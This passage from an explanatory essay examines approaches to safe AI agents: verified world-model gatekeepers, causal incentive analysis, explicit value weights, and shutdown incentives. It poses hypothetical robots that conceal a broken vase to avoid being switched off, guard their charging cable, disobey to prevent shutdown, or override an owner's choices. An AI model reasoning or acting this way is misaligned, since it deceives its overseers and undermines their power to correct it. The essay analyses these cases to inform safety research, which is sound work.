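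### Twenty decisions a day

Suppose engineers have proved that the robot does no harm in any situation its model covers, and suppose the model covers 98 percent of the situations the robot meets. If the robot makes 1,000 decisions a day, the proof does not apply to an average of 20 of them.

Most of the 20 uncovered situations will probably be harmless. If one in a thousand causes an injury, the robot will injure someone about every 50 days. Engineers can't get this rate from the proof, so they would have to estimate it by testing, just as they would for a large model. The uncovered situations will also tend to be unusual ones, such as a visitor's oxygen tank or a kitchen fire, where mistakes do more harm.

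A safety guarantee is weaker over a whole period than for a single step. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 2 percent and a day has 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of a safe day is about two in a billion. The real probability may be far higher, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm, but the proof does not show that it is. Guaranteeing a 99 percent chance of a safe day would require a model that is wrong in at most about one step in 100,000. For a safe year, the limit would be about one in 36 million.

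### A gatekeeper built from a world model

That formula comes from the most ambitious version of the idea, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The group is mostly Western and includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, who questioned Zhu about control in 2023. They argue that testing alone can never establish that a powerful AI is safe, because testers may miss the input that causes a disaster and an AI might behave differently when it detects a test.

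They want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee instead, using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks an output against the specification and issues a certificate that others can check.

If the household robot proposes to carry a hot pan past its owner, for instance, the specification might require the chance of burning anyone to stay below one in a million. The world model would contain the layout of the kitchen, the robot's speed and the ways the owner might move. The verifier would compute an upper bound on the chance of a burn. If the bound is low enough, the robot goes ahead, and otherwise it has to propose something else.

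People are the hardest part of this to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They propose listing the things a person might do, without saying how likely each one is, and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. The robot must then be safe whether the owner stops, steps left or steps right. This is a good way to avoid relying on a guess, but fewer plans pass as the list grows. If the owner might do anything at all, including grab the pan, the only plan that passes may be to leave the pan on the stove.

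In Zhu's proposal, the AI that makes the plans can be a large model, such as the one that handles images and text in the paper's household example. The guarantee would hold even if nobody could interpret that model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a reason for putting the readable part outside the agent. A readable description of the world may be easier to produce than a readable description of a skilled agent, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. If they are right, explicit causal models could help make AI safe without giving explicit agents much of an advantage.

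They also answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An AI able to carry out a complicated plan against humanity would itself need an accurate picture of the world, so if the danger is real, accurate models must be possible.

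The last reply is weaker than it seems, because a guarantee has to cover every route an attacker could take, while the attacker needs an accurate model of only one that works.

### Proofs about homes and proofs about software

The fullest criticism of the proposal is Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 would not fail because of its own bugs, but this proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of the risk. Self-driving cars also use verified components, but no manufacturer can prove that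 its cars will not crash.

Dickson's next two objections concern biology, where Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested checking that a DNA sequence is not dangerous. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect simulator, researchers would need data about the body's starting state, but mapping one millionth of a human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk criticizing the same kind of proposal, says the biology is something like a thousand years of progress away.

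Dickson also expects AI to help much more with proving theorems than with building models, at least until AI is so advanced that help with models comes too late. Even a valid proof doesn't establish that the buyer has the machine it describes. A chatbot user, for example, cannot check what is running on the company's servers.

A commenter on Dickson's post objected that it attacks a bigger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made. One of the nearer-term examples they gave is a DNA machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, which requires a list and a way to check against it, but no simulation of bodies. Proofs also don't always need a simulation. A weight on an ideal spring conserves energy, so a physicist can work out the farthest it will swing without computing its path. Engineers can also choose designs that are easy to prove things about, as they would for a verified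 lock or a remote off switch.

These replies preserve many useful guarantees but make them narrower. Engineers might prove that a household robot's arm never pushes with more than 50 newtons, given some trust in its motors. To prove that the robot never harms its owner, they would need a model of everything that can harm him, including a missed pill.

Later events fit this division fairly well. Dalrymple went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He cancelled its plan to fund a team to develop specialized AI for the proposed workflow. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme also broadened the intended use of its tools from controlling physical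 systems to software and hardware more generally, partly because results come faster there.

Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million had moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof by May 2026. The programme had also originally planned to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann thinks timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

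There is good evidence that this narrower work can succeed. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research project in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Proofs used to take so much expert labour that they were practical only for small systems, but AI is changing that. The AI that writes the proofs need not be trustworthy or readable, because a small, trusted program checks each one. People still have to decide what to prove, and Ammann expects them to focus on the specifications and assumptions. The programme still plans to extend to power grids, medical devices and robots that operate among people, where Dickson's objections will matter most.

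### When an accurate model includes the overseer

The dangers discussed so far arise when the model leaves something out. A complete and accurate model creates a different problem, because it also describes the people who oversee the agent.

Everitt and colleagues study an agent's incentives with diagrams in which arrows connect the agent's decision, the variables it affects and the agent's objective. One of their examples is a program that chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible from a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect what the user clicks on. To test whether the program gains by changing opinions, they ask whether the number of clicks would change if the posts stayed the same but the user had the opinions that some other posts would have produced. If so, the program has what they call an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions. They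 prove that an agent can have such an incentive over a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the objective.

An agent's causal model can include how its actions affect an overseer's decisions, just as it can include how they affect the user's opinions. Suppose the robot has broken a vase. It values a day of looking after its owner at 10 and a day switched off at 0. If it reports the accident, there is a 30 percent chance that the owner will switch it off for the day, so the expected value is 7. If it sweeps up the pieces and keeps quiet, the chance falls to 5 percent, and the expected value is 9.5. A robot that plans with an accurate model of the owner will keep quiet, unless it also values honesty at more than 2.5 points. A robot with a cruder model, with no arrow from its report to the owner's decision, would expect no gain from hiding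 the accident.

Better prediction can therefore make an agent less safe if its values give it a reason to steer people. Engineers could delete the arrow from the robot's model, but then they would be relying on a model they know is false. They could also change the objective so that no causal path to it runs through the overseer, but this is hard when the robot can work only while switched on.

Everitt and colleagues analyse a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy, and assume that the agent chooses optimally. A path in the diagram shows that an incentive may exist, but not how strong it is or whether a real, imperfect agent will act on it. The method suits explicit designs because engineers can read the arrows from the agent's model and have a program search them for dangerous paths. But it works from the agent's objective and surroundings, so researchers can also apply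 it to a large model if they know what training has led the model to pursue.

### Large models need world models too

The proponents' contrast assumes that large models have no causal model. Peng and colleagues cite experiments in which LLMs had particular trouble with causal reasoning, but those experiments tested models from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about what later models can do. A mathematical result gives a more general reason to doubt the assumption.

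*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings, regardless of how developers built or trained it. The term "world model" is used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply it to anything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing one. Richens and colleagues use it specifically for an estimate, for each state s and action a, of the probability P that the next state will be s′.

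They obtain these probabilities by offering the agent choices. In a simplified version, an engineer tells the robot that it will try to lift a wet glass 100 times and can aim to succeed either at least k times or fewer than k times. If it chooses "at least k" when k is 85 and switches to "fewer" when k is above 90, the engineer can infer from these choices, without inspecting the network, that a lift works about 90 percent of the time.

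The more capable the agent, the more accurate this estimate must be. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and let δ be its failure rate, which measures how far its chance of success falls short of the best possible one. The error in the estimate of P is then at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an event with a probability of one half, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 must have a model accurate to within about 7 percentage points. At n = 1,001, the limit is about 2 points.

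The formula is less reassuring about rare events. If a glass shatters once in 1,000 lifts, the first agent's estimate could be off by nearly 0.5 percentage points, almost five times the true probability. So an agent can be very competent without knowing much about unusual accidents, which an overseer would most like to ask about.

The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, fixed probabilities and an agent that observes everything. It further assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other, which fails in any home where something can break permanently or someone can die. The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, and Richens and colleagues prove that such agents' choices reveal nothing useful about these probabilities. However, the researchers' method still recovered accurate models in experiments with agents that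 fell well short of the required competence. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), deals with causal structure more directly. It shows that agents that keep making good decisions under many different interventions in their surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model. This guarantee, too, depends on the agent coping with a wide range of changes.

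These results imply that a large model that can achieve varied, long-term goals must have a world model, so the difference between the two kinds of design is smaller than Zhu suggests. A large model that cannot achieve such goals may lack a world model, but it is also less likely to escape human control. The explicit design still has the advantage that engineers can read its world model, correct an arrow and search for harmful plans before the robot moves. With a large model, they have to reconstruct the world model from its choices or its internal activity.

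That advantage lasts only while the written model is the one the agent uses. The theorems apply to any architecture, including BIGAI's. If an agent starts to succeed at goals that its written model does not cover, its learned parts must be supplying the missing knowledge, and an inspector who reads only the written model will not find it.

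## Values written into the system: how they work and who chooses them

A robot with an accurate causal model can work out how to lock its owner out of his study as easily as how to help him in. In Zhu's argument, the robot's values determine which it does. The third premise is that built-in values direct the system's choice of goals and match what people want. Either part can fail without the other, because good values may have little effect on what a system does, and a system may faithfully follow values that leave out something important.

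### Five levels of value

BIGAI's framework keeps an agent's values separate from its architecture and abilities. The values are functions that rank possible states of the world, and the agent uses these rankings to set its own goals. Two household robots with the same architecture and abilities would act differently if one ranked a clear table above everything else and the other put its owner's health first.

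Peng and colleagues use this division in their Tong Test. An agent's result consists of six numbers, five for abilities (vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning) and one for values. The value score has five levels, which Hannas and colleagues list as basic and advanced values concerning the agent itself, basic and advanced social values, and group value. The scale draws on psychological theories such as Maslow's hierarchy of needs, and runs from survival and bodily needs, through emotional and social values, to the values of a group. Its starting point, the agent's own survival, will matter when somebody wants to switch the agent off.

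To test an agent's values, examiners put it in a room, give it no task, and watch what it does. If it moves a cup from the edge of a table to somewhere safer, that counts as evidence that it values safety. Peng and colleagues also ask how a household agent would react to a crying baby, or to a small child who wants sharp scissors.

The situations are well chosen, but the examiners infer the agent's values from its behaviour rather than reading them directly. An agent might move the cup because it values tidiness or because it has practised in similar rooms. Developers could give the same test to a large model in a robot body. Peng and colleagues also allow the value system to be explicit, implicit or a mixture, and suggest that agents could learn values from people's preferences, much as large models do. An agent could therefore pass the Tong Test with implicit values that nobody could read,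 and it would then lack the advantage over a large model that Zhu argues for.

### Seven weights and a sum

The values in ValuePlanner, which BIGAI developed with Peking and Tsinghua universities, are easy to read because they come with seven numbers. *Bridging Values and Behavior* defines the values roughly as follows:

- Physiological security: food, rest and bodily comfort.
- Environmental security: safe, orderly and predictable surroundings.
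- Hedonism: immediate pleasure.
- Stimulation: novelty, challenge and exploration.
- Achievement: gaining knowledge and completing worthwhile projects.
- Stewardship: looking after the home and the things in it.
- Enrichment: making routine activities more satisfying, for example by tidying up before sitting down to relax.

Each value has a weight, and a full set of weights is called a "persona". The agent is supposed to find the course of action with the largest total gain:

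Total gain = Σ (weight of a value × gain in that value),

where the sum covers all seven values and every step the agent takes. The weights express the persona's preferences, but the gains are meant to be objective, so cleaning a dirty table adds the same amount to stewardship for every persona.

Suppose stewardship has a weight of 0.6, stimulation has 0.4 and the other five values have 0. Action A, cleaning the kitchen, gains 5 points for stewardship and 1 for stimulation. Action B, trying out a drum kit, gains 1 point for stewardship and 8 for stimulation.

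- A: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4
- B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 8 = 3.8

The agent plays the drums. An owner who would prefer a clean kitchen can work out how far to change the weights. If the two weights still add up to 1, cleaning (action A) wins once the weight on stewardship goes above about 0.64. But the result depends just as much on how many points each action gains. If the drums gained 7 points for stimulation instead of 8, the two actions would tie.

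In ValuePlanner, a language model estimates the gains, and no separate program calculates the total before the agent acts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 takes the weights and a list of facts about the home, then proposes a series of goals, such as a full cup or a clean table. The same model, in a separate role as critic, checks whether other goals would gain more and returns the list for revision. A conventional planning program finds the actions that achieve each goal. After the agent acts, another OpenAI model, GPT-5, rates the gain in each value from 0 to 10, and the formula turns these ratings into a score.

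The researchers tested ValuePlanner in a simulated home with 94 objects. The ten scenarios combined five personas with two starting conditions, such as rested and full or exhausted and hungry. The researchers compared ValuePlanner with four other agents built on language models and gave them all the same descriptions of the seven values. ReAct decides one step at a time, Reflexion criticizes its own earlier attempts, Plan-and-Solve makes one plan and follows it, and D2A acts on desires such as hunger.

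| Agent | Total value gain | Match between behaviour and persona | Types of action used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.27 |
| Reflexion | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.10 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.07 |

ValuePlanner's value gain was 43 percent higher than that of the next best agent, though scores varied widely between runs. To measure the match with the persona, the researchers had GPT-5 guess the order of the weights from the agent's actions alone, then compared its guess with the true order, where 1 is a perfect match. This score bears most directly on the third premise, because it measures whether an agent's behaviour reflects the values its designers gave it. ValuePlanner did no better on it than ReAct, a much simpler agent. Its higher value gain means that it achieved more for its values, which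 would be a drawback if those values were wrong.

The gain also seems to come mostly from the language model. Without the critic, ValuePlanner scored 12.42, barely more than D2A. Two rounds of criticism raised this to 14.61, and four rounds to 17.08.

The weights do still affect behaviour. From the same starting condition, an agent with a "Hedonist" persona chose leisure, while one with a "Steward" persona cleaned. An exhausted "Achiever" slept before starting on its projects. In a small study, people who watched 16 of ValuePlanner's runs guessed the order of its weights better than chance. In another, 13 people compared pairs of runs, and their preferences agreed well with GPT-5's scores. These results give the first half of the premise some support, at least in a simulated home.

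### What the seven values leave out

The list is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values. *Bridging Values and Behavior* drops power, tradition and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). The researchers argue that these have no natural place in the daily life of a single agent at home, which has nobody to dominate, no cultural community and no wider society to care about. They also merge benevolence, or care for others, and conformity, or following rules, into a single value called stewardship. They argue that in a home with no other people, both amount to nurturing and maintaining the surroundings.

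These are reasonable choices for a simulator in which the agent lives alone, but they would be poor choices for a robot that looks after an elderly man. Stewardship, as the paper defines it, concerns plants, repairs, resources and tidiness, and physiological security concerns the agent's own hunger and tiredness. None of the seven values refers to the man's health, so the robot could gain points for stewardship by throwing away his pills to tidy the table.

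The scores also leave out the effect on the neighbours. If the agent plays the drums at eleven at night, action B still scores 3.8, because disturbing them doesn't reduce any of the seven gains. Designers could add an eighth value, consideration for others, with a weight of 0.1. If the noise counted as −5 on that value, B would fall to 3.3 and the agent would clean the kitchen. But GPT-5's scale runs from 0 to 10, so the designers would also have to change it to allow negative scores.

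Even then, if the drums became more exciting and B gained 10 points for stimulation, it would score 4.1 after the deduction and win again, leaving the neighbours unprotected. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one value can outweigh any harm to another. Designers who want to rule something out altogether need a separate constraint, which is a good reason for Peng and colleagues' demand that independent systems regulate a value-driven agent.

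Explicit values have a clear advantage here, because a critic can see from one table that universalism is missing before anyone installs the robot. If a large model had learned to ignore the neighbours, its developers would probably find out only by testing it in a situation with neighbours. But the table won't show everything that influences ValuePlanner's choices, because GPT-4.1 may also have learned in training that people shouldn't play drums at night.

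### Learning what a commander wants

A system can also learn its weights from the person it works for. Zhu and colleagues in Los Angeles and Beijing tried this in an online game, described in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2022).

Each of 135 participants commanded three robot scouts, which had to find a safe path across an unknown map of 20 by 20 squares. On the way, the scouts could save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map or collect gold. Only the commander knew how important each of these four goals was, expressed as percentages adding up to 100.

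In each round, every scout proposed a route, and the commander accepted or rejected it. The scouts used these answers to update their estimate of the percentages. For example, if the commander rejected a detour to collect gold and accepted a direct route, the scouts would raise their estimate for time and lower it for gold. They also assumed that the commander was trying to teach them, so they considered why the commander had given this combination of answers and not another.

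Yuan and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposed routes, another also saw a short reason for each route, and the third saw a full account of each route's costs and benefits and of the scouts' current priorities. The researchers compared the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true one, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with short ones and 0.5 with full ones, though the difference between short and full was not significant.

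These results are modest. If no goals are tied, a correlation of 0.5 means the scouts put three quarters of the pairs of goals in the right order, when guessing would get half of them right. The estimates settled about a quarter of the way through the game. By then the scouts had learned most of what they were going to learn, but they still got a good deal wrong. BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023) describes this as the robot aligning with the user's values by that point, which overstates the result.

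The experiment provides stronger evidence for showing people a machine's values. Participants also had to estimate the scouts' current priorities. Their estimates settled about halfway through the game when they received full explanations, and about three quarters of the way through when they received short ones. Without explanations, the estimates didn't improve significantly (p = 0.776), even though these participants had watched the scouts for the whole game. This is a problem for the Tong Test, whose examiners have to infer an agent's values by watching it.

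In this game, the scouts' values matched the commanders' less well when the commanders saw no explanations, but the commanders' trust in the scouts did not differ significantly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this may be because the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make catastrophic mistakes. The result contrasts with Zhu's 2023 essay, which made shared values the core of trust.

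A household robot would have a harder job. The game gave its commanders exact priorities, while the old man has never expressed his as percentages and may change them within a day. The scouts also chose among four goals that the researchers had listed, so they could not have discovered that a commander cared about a fifth. A system that learns its user's priorities will also learn those of a user who intends harm, such as a burglar.

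### Morality that develops from within

Zeng Yi doubts that either approach would be enough for a very capable AI. In an interview published by China Daily, he says the risks can be minimized only when AI has its own morality and doesn't merely comply with ethical rules. Supporting this view in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that training an AI to label acts as good or evil doesn't give it moral knowledge. They hold that knowledge requires understanding, which requires thinking, and that only a machine with a sense of self can think.

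They support the last step with Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". But Descartes inferred from his thinking that he existed. Even if he was right, it doesn't follow that engineers must build a self into a machine before it can think.

The proposal doesn't depend entirely on this argument. Zeng and colleagues also point out that human morality probably grew out of mammals' care for their young and later extended to mates, relatives and larger groups. They want AI to develop in a similar way. Zeng's lecture slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, list the steps: the AI learns to perceive itself, distinguish itself from others, understand what they think and share what they feel, and from there develops altruism and moral intuition. He compares this with the idea of innate moral knowledge in the work of the Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529).

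His team has tested a small part of the idea in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), with an experiment based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. A simulated agent moves around a small grid with vats in some squares. It earns 1 point for reaching a target and loses 0.01 for every step. It gets no points for rescuing the person trapped in a vat and loses none for smashing an empty one.

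The agent learns from experience what happens when it enters a vat, which is that it stays trapped until the end of the round. It also invents many random objectives and estimates how well it could achieve each one from any position. To decide whether an action would help another person, it imagines being in that person's position and calculates the average change in these estimates. Most objectives are easier to achieve outside a vat, so smashing the vat counts as a help. The agent uses the same estimates to measure damage to its surroundings. Its full reward, apart from a constant that rescales it, is

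task reward − α × damage + β × help to others.

In a layout where rescuing the person required a detour, an ordinary learning agent never made the rescue, while the new agent did in 99.8 percent of the last 100 training rounds. In a layout with nobody trapped, the ordinary agent left 3.8 percent of the vats intact, against 99.2 percent for the new one. Both added terms were necessary. Without the term for help, the agent almost never rescued anyone. Without the term for damage, it smashed nearly all the vats in the layout with nobody trapped and about half of them in a second such layout, where the complete agent smashed a third.

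Tong and colleagues wrote the formula for helping others and chose α and β, although they describe this altruism as autonomous and the task reward includes nothing about the trapped person. As with ValuePlanner, the designers decided what would count and by how much. When they set α and β to 1, the agent tended to smash empty vats to take a shortcut, while higher settings mostly gave similar results. The method worked on a spiking neural network as well as an ordinary one, so the altruism didn't depend on imitating the brain. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the environment is too simple and that the agent doesn't need to understand morality.

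The formula also leaves out what the other person wants. If a child were hiding in a dry vat during hide-and-seek, the agent would still calculate that most objectives are easier to achieve outside, and it would smash the vat.

Empathy doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since people have it and still cheat and kill. Zeng and colleagues accept that an AI which understands people's thoughts could use that understanding to deceive them. They therefore want to keep outside supervision, with red lines that the AI must never cross and people making the final decisions. They say this combination has to be in place while AI is still controllable.

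Their proposal also departs from the third premise in a more basic way. They see no good reason for an AI at or above human level to keep conventional human values, and want people and AI to shape a new set of values together. According to Zeng's slides, human values will also have to adapt. In Zhu's argument, people keep control because the system's values agree with theirs. If both sets of values can change, a disagreement no longer shows which side is wrong. The robot might decide, for example, that the old man would be better off without his evening whisky and start hiding the bottle. He may call this a fault, but the robot could treat it as a disagreement in which he ought to reconsider his values. He can overrule the robot only if the outside supervision works.

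### Prejudice and cooperating modules

In *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战*, Xu Yingjin (2025), a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, uses the Chinese large model DeepSeek to argue that no large model can be properly aligned. He approaches alignment through how a mind corrects itself, and distinguishes prejudgement from prejudice. A prejudgement is a quick generalization that saves mental effort, such as "couriers are always in a hurry". It becomes a prejudice when someone keeps it despite clear evidence against it. An aligned AI should be able to use the generalization but drop it when shown a picture of a courier politely handing over a parcel.

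Xu argues that an AI needs separate modules working together to do this. Memory should record the source of each piece of information and how reliable that source is, so that one reliable counterexample can outweigh many unreliable reports. A reasoning module can then lower its confidence in the generalization. Large models mix text from many sources and lose much of this information about them, so Xu thinks they can't correct themselves in the same way.

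Xu doesn't test a modular system that does what he describes. He discusses two designs, one by the AI scientist Yann LeCun and one by Pei Wang of Temple University. He admits that LeCun's design works mainly with visual information and can't yet represent the abstract ideas involved in prejudice. His evidence against large models includes a few conversations with chatbots and a report that ChatGPT could handle only about 4,000 characters at a time, a limit that leading models had far exceeded by 2025.

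His definition of prejudice is still useful because it concerns how a system treats evidence, which engineers can test. But it only helps with beliefs that evidence can correct. The robot can learn from experience that most couriers are polite, but no amount of experience with couriers will teach it whether its owner's afternoon nap is more important than receiving a parcel on time.

### Who gets to choose

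Xu describes two ways for developers to handle disagreements about values and names them after ancient Chinese dynasties. The Zhou gave local lords considerable freedom, and he compares this with DeepSeek, which users can download and retrain to suit their own values. They can also remove its safeguards. The Qin imposed uniform rules from the centre, and he compares this with ChatGPT, whose developer decides what is acceptable for everyone. He mentions that OpenAI used workers in Kenya to filter discriminatory material out of its training text. In his view, the Qin approach suppresses cultural diversity.

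Developers of large models also choose values, but they don't choose all the values their models end up with. Xu posed as an unmarried woman with a good income and asked DeepSeek whether she should follow her parents' advice and marry soon. It advised her to put her own wishes first. Xu considers this typical of Western liberalism and at odds with Confucian ideas about family, and he blames the internet text the model learned from. If he is right, a Chinese company released a model with values that nobody at the company had deliberately chosen.

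Xu's idea of alignment also contains political choices. He wants AI to respect cultural diversity but reject extremely harmful ideas, among which he includes separatism and subversion as well as terrorism and xenophobia. Separatism and subversion are crimes against the state under Chinese law, and the authorities have used these charges against peaceful critics. An AI that rejected "subversion" might reject terrorism, criticism of the government or both, depending on who wrote the definition.

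Hannas and colleagues take this concern furthest, arguing that built-in socialist values would keep AI within bounds that suit the Party and also reinforce state ideology, "potentially forever". This is their interpretation of where Zhu's approach could lead, and they don't cite a plan by Zhu to build Party doctrine into an agent. They also describe his aim as a value system that matches its users' values, which may differ from the Party's.

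Peng and colleagues, who include Zhu, want independent controls on an agent so that it follows the values of human society and not "the values of specific individuals or organizations". Read literally, this would exclude a ruling party as well as a company. But societies disagree about values, and somebody has to decide what society wants before an engineer can write it down. A government could easily claim that role. The highest level of the Tong Test, group value, does not solve this problem either, because a robot that serves its group may still treat outsiders badly.

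ValuePlanner does not directly support the political reading. Its seven values come from an international theory in psychology, and they include pleasure and novelty but nothing about the nation or the Party. However, the design would make political control easy. Whoever maintains the list could add "loyalty" as an eighth value and give it a large weight without changing the rest of the program. To do the same with a large model, they would have to retrain it or add instructions and then test whether the change had worked.

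Explicit values would leave the old man in the flat better off than the user of a large model only if he could see and change the list of values, or if a regulator made the manufacturer publish it.

Even a published list would not cover every choice that went into ValuePlanner. The system uses an OpenAI model to propose and criticize its goals, and OpenAI trained that model according to its own ideas of acceptable behaviour. Changing all seven weights would not alter that training.

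## Self-directed agents: whether they accept correction and shutdown

Zhu's argument lacks the premise that the system accepts correction, and readable, shared values do not guarantee that it will. An agent's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off is called corrigibility. It matters more for Zhu's kind of AI than for most others, because BIGAI wants agents that decide for themselves what to do.

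### Tasks that nobody assigned

Peng and colleagues list "self-driven task generation" among the five features that general AI must have. They argue that engineers can write only a finite number of rules and training examples, and that a home with small children or a city after an earthquake will produce situations that none of them covers. A robot that waits for orders might ignore a crying baby because nobody had trained it to respond.

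But this independence removes two checks. When the old man asks the robot to clear the table, he has chosen the task, and he will notice if the robot starts on something else. The task also ends, and the robot then has nothing to gain by staying on. A robot that derives its own tasks from the value "owner's health" never finishes. If it counts 10 points for each day of looking after him and expects to serve another 1,000 days, it would lose 10,000 points if it were permanently shut down today.

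This calculation is as readable as the plan to lock the study. But the robot may derive dozens of tasks a day from that one value, and its owner would have to spot "keep the charging cable where nobody can unplug it" among them. The lowest level of BIGAI's scale of values is the agent's own survival, which also gives an agent a more direct reason to resist shutdown.

### Why most goals favour staying on

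An agent may have a reason to protect itself even if nobody has given it the goal of surviving. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that certain "drives" will appear in sufficiently advanced AI "of any design" unless its makers explicitly counteract them. Self-preservation is one, because an agent that is switched off cannot pursue its goal. Money, energy and computing power also help with most goals, so an agent has a reason to gather them. This idea is called instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same means. When Omohundro presented the paper at a 2008 conference of general-AI researchers, he said his argument covered all the systems they had discussed there.

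Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a formal version of part of this argument. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many reward functions, each of which assigns scores to the possible states of the world.

In a small example, the robot can let its owner switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four states gets a random score between 0 and 1, each is equally likely to have the highest, so staying on is best in three quarters of cases. On average, the robot scores 0.75 if it stays on and picks the best of the three states, and 0.5 if it is switched off. If it could choose among 99 states by staying on, staying on would be best in 99 percent of cases.

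This comes from a symmetry. If a set of scores makes "off" the best state, swapping the score of "off" with that of any of the other three states makes staying on best. Each set of scores that favours shutdown therefore corresponds to three that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove that similar symmetries exist in many environments where somebody can shut down or destroy the agent.

The theorem applies to agents that act optimally in a simplified mathematical world, and Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible. It also covers most reward functions, not all, and a designer could choose one that gives "off" the highest score. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which reviews these results, cites Turner's argument that trained systems do not generally optimize the reward used in their training. Whether today's leading models represent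 shutdown as undesirable is therefore an open empirical question.

That caution is more reassuring about large models than about explicit designs. Training can shape a large model's behaviour without giving it a single goal to maximize. Hu's architecture always takes the action with the highest weight, so it is much more like the agent in the theorem.

### How far an agent would go

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes what would help an agent from what the agent will do. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He argues that to predict a catastrophe, one has to show that an AI would care so little about people that it would permanently disempower them to gain power, not just that power would be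 useful to it. Thorstad thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish this.

Thorstad is hopeful partly because language models don't need people to write out their goals by hand, so his objection may not help Zhu, whose engineers could add fairness and respect for the law to an agent's values. He can easily see how goals could go badly wrong if developers had to formalize them and code them into an agent, but he argues that language models have learned enough about morality to avoid many such mistakes. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. A refusal in a chat is weak evidence of what a powerful agent would do, but Thorstad's argument is still a challenge to anyone who prefers a written list of values.

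He also describes a failure he calls "rapid swamping", in which an agent values something so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering people. A weighted sum allows this, as it did with the drums. If the robot loses 100 points for disobeying its owner and 10,000 for a permanent shutdown, it will disobey to avoid the shutdown.

### The off-switch game

An agent has less reason to resist shutdown if it isn't sure that what it is about to do is good. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) analyses this case using a robot that tries to maximize value for a person but doesn't know exactly what the person wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

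Suppose the robot is considering throwing out a box of old letters. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its owner would be glad, which is worth +10, and a 40 percent chance that he would be upset, which is worth −10. He knows which is true. The robot's options have these expected values:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Let the owner decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

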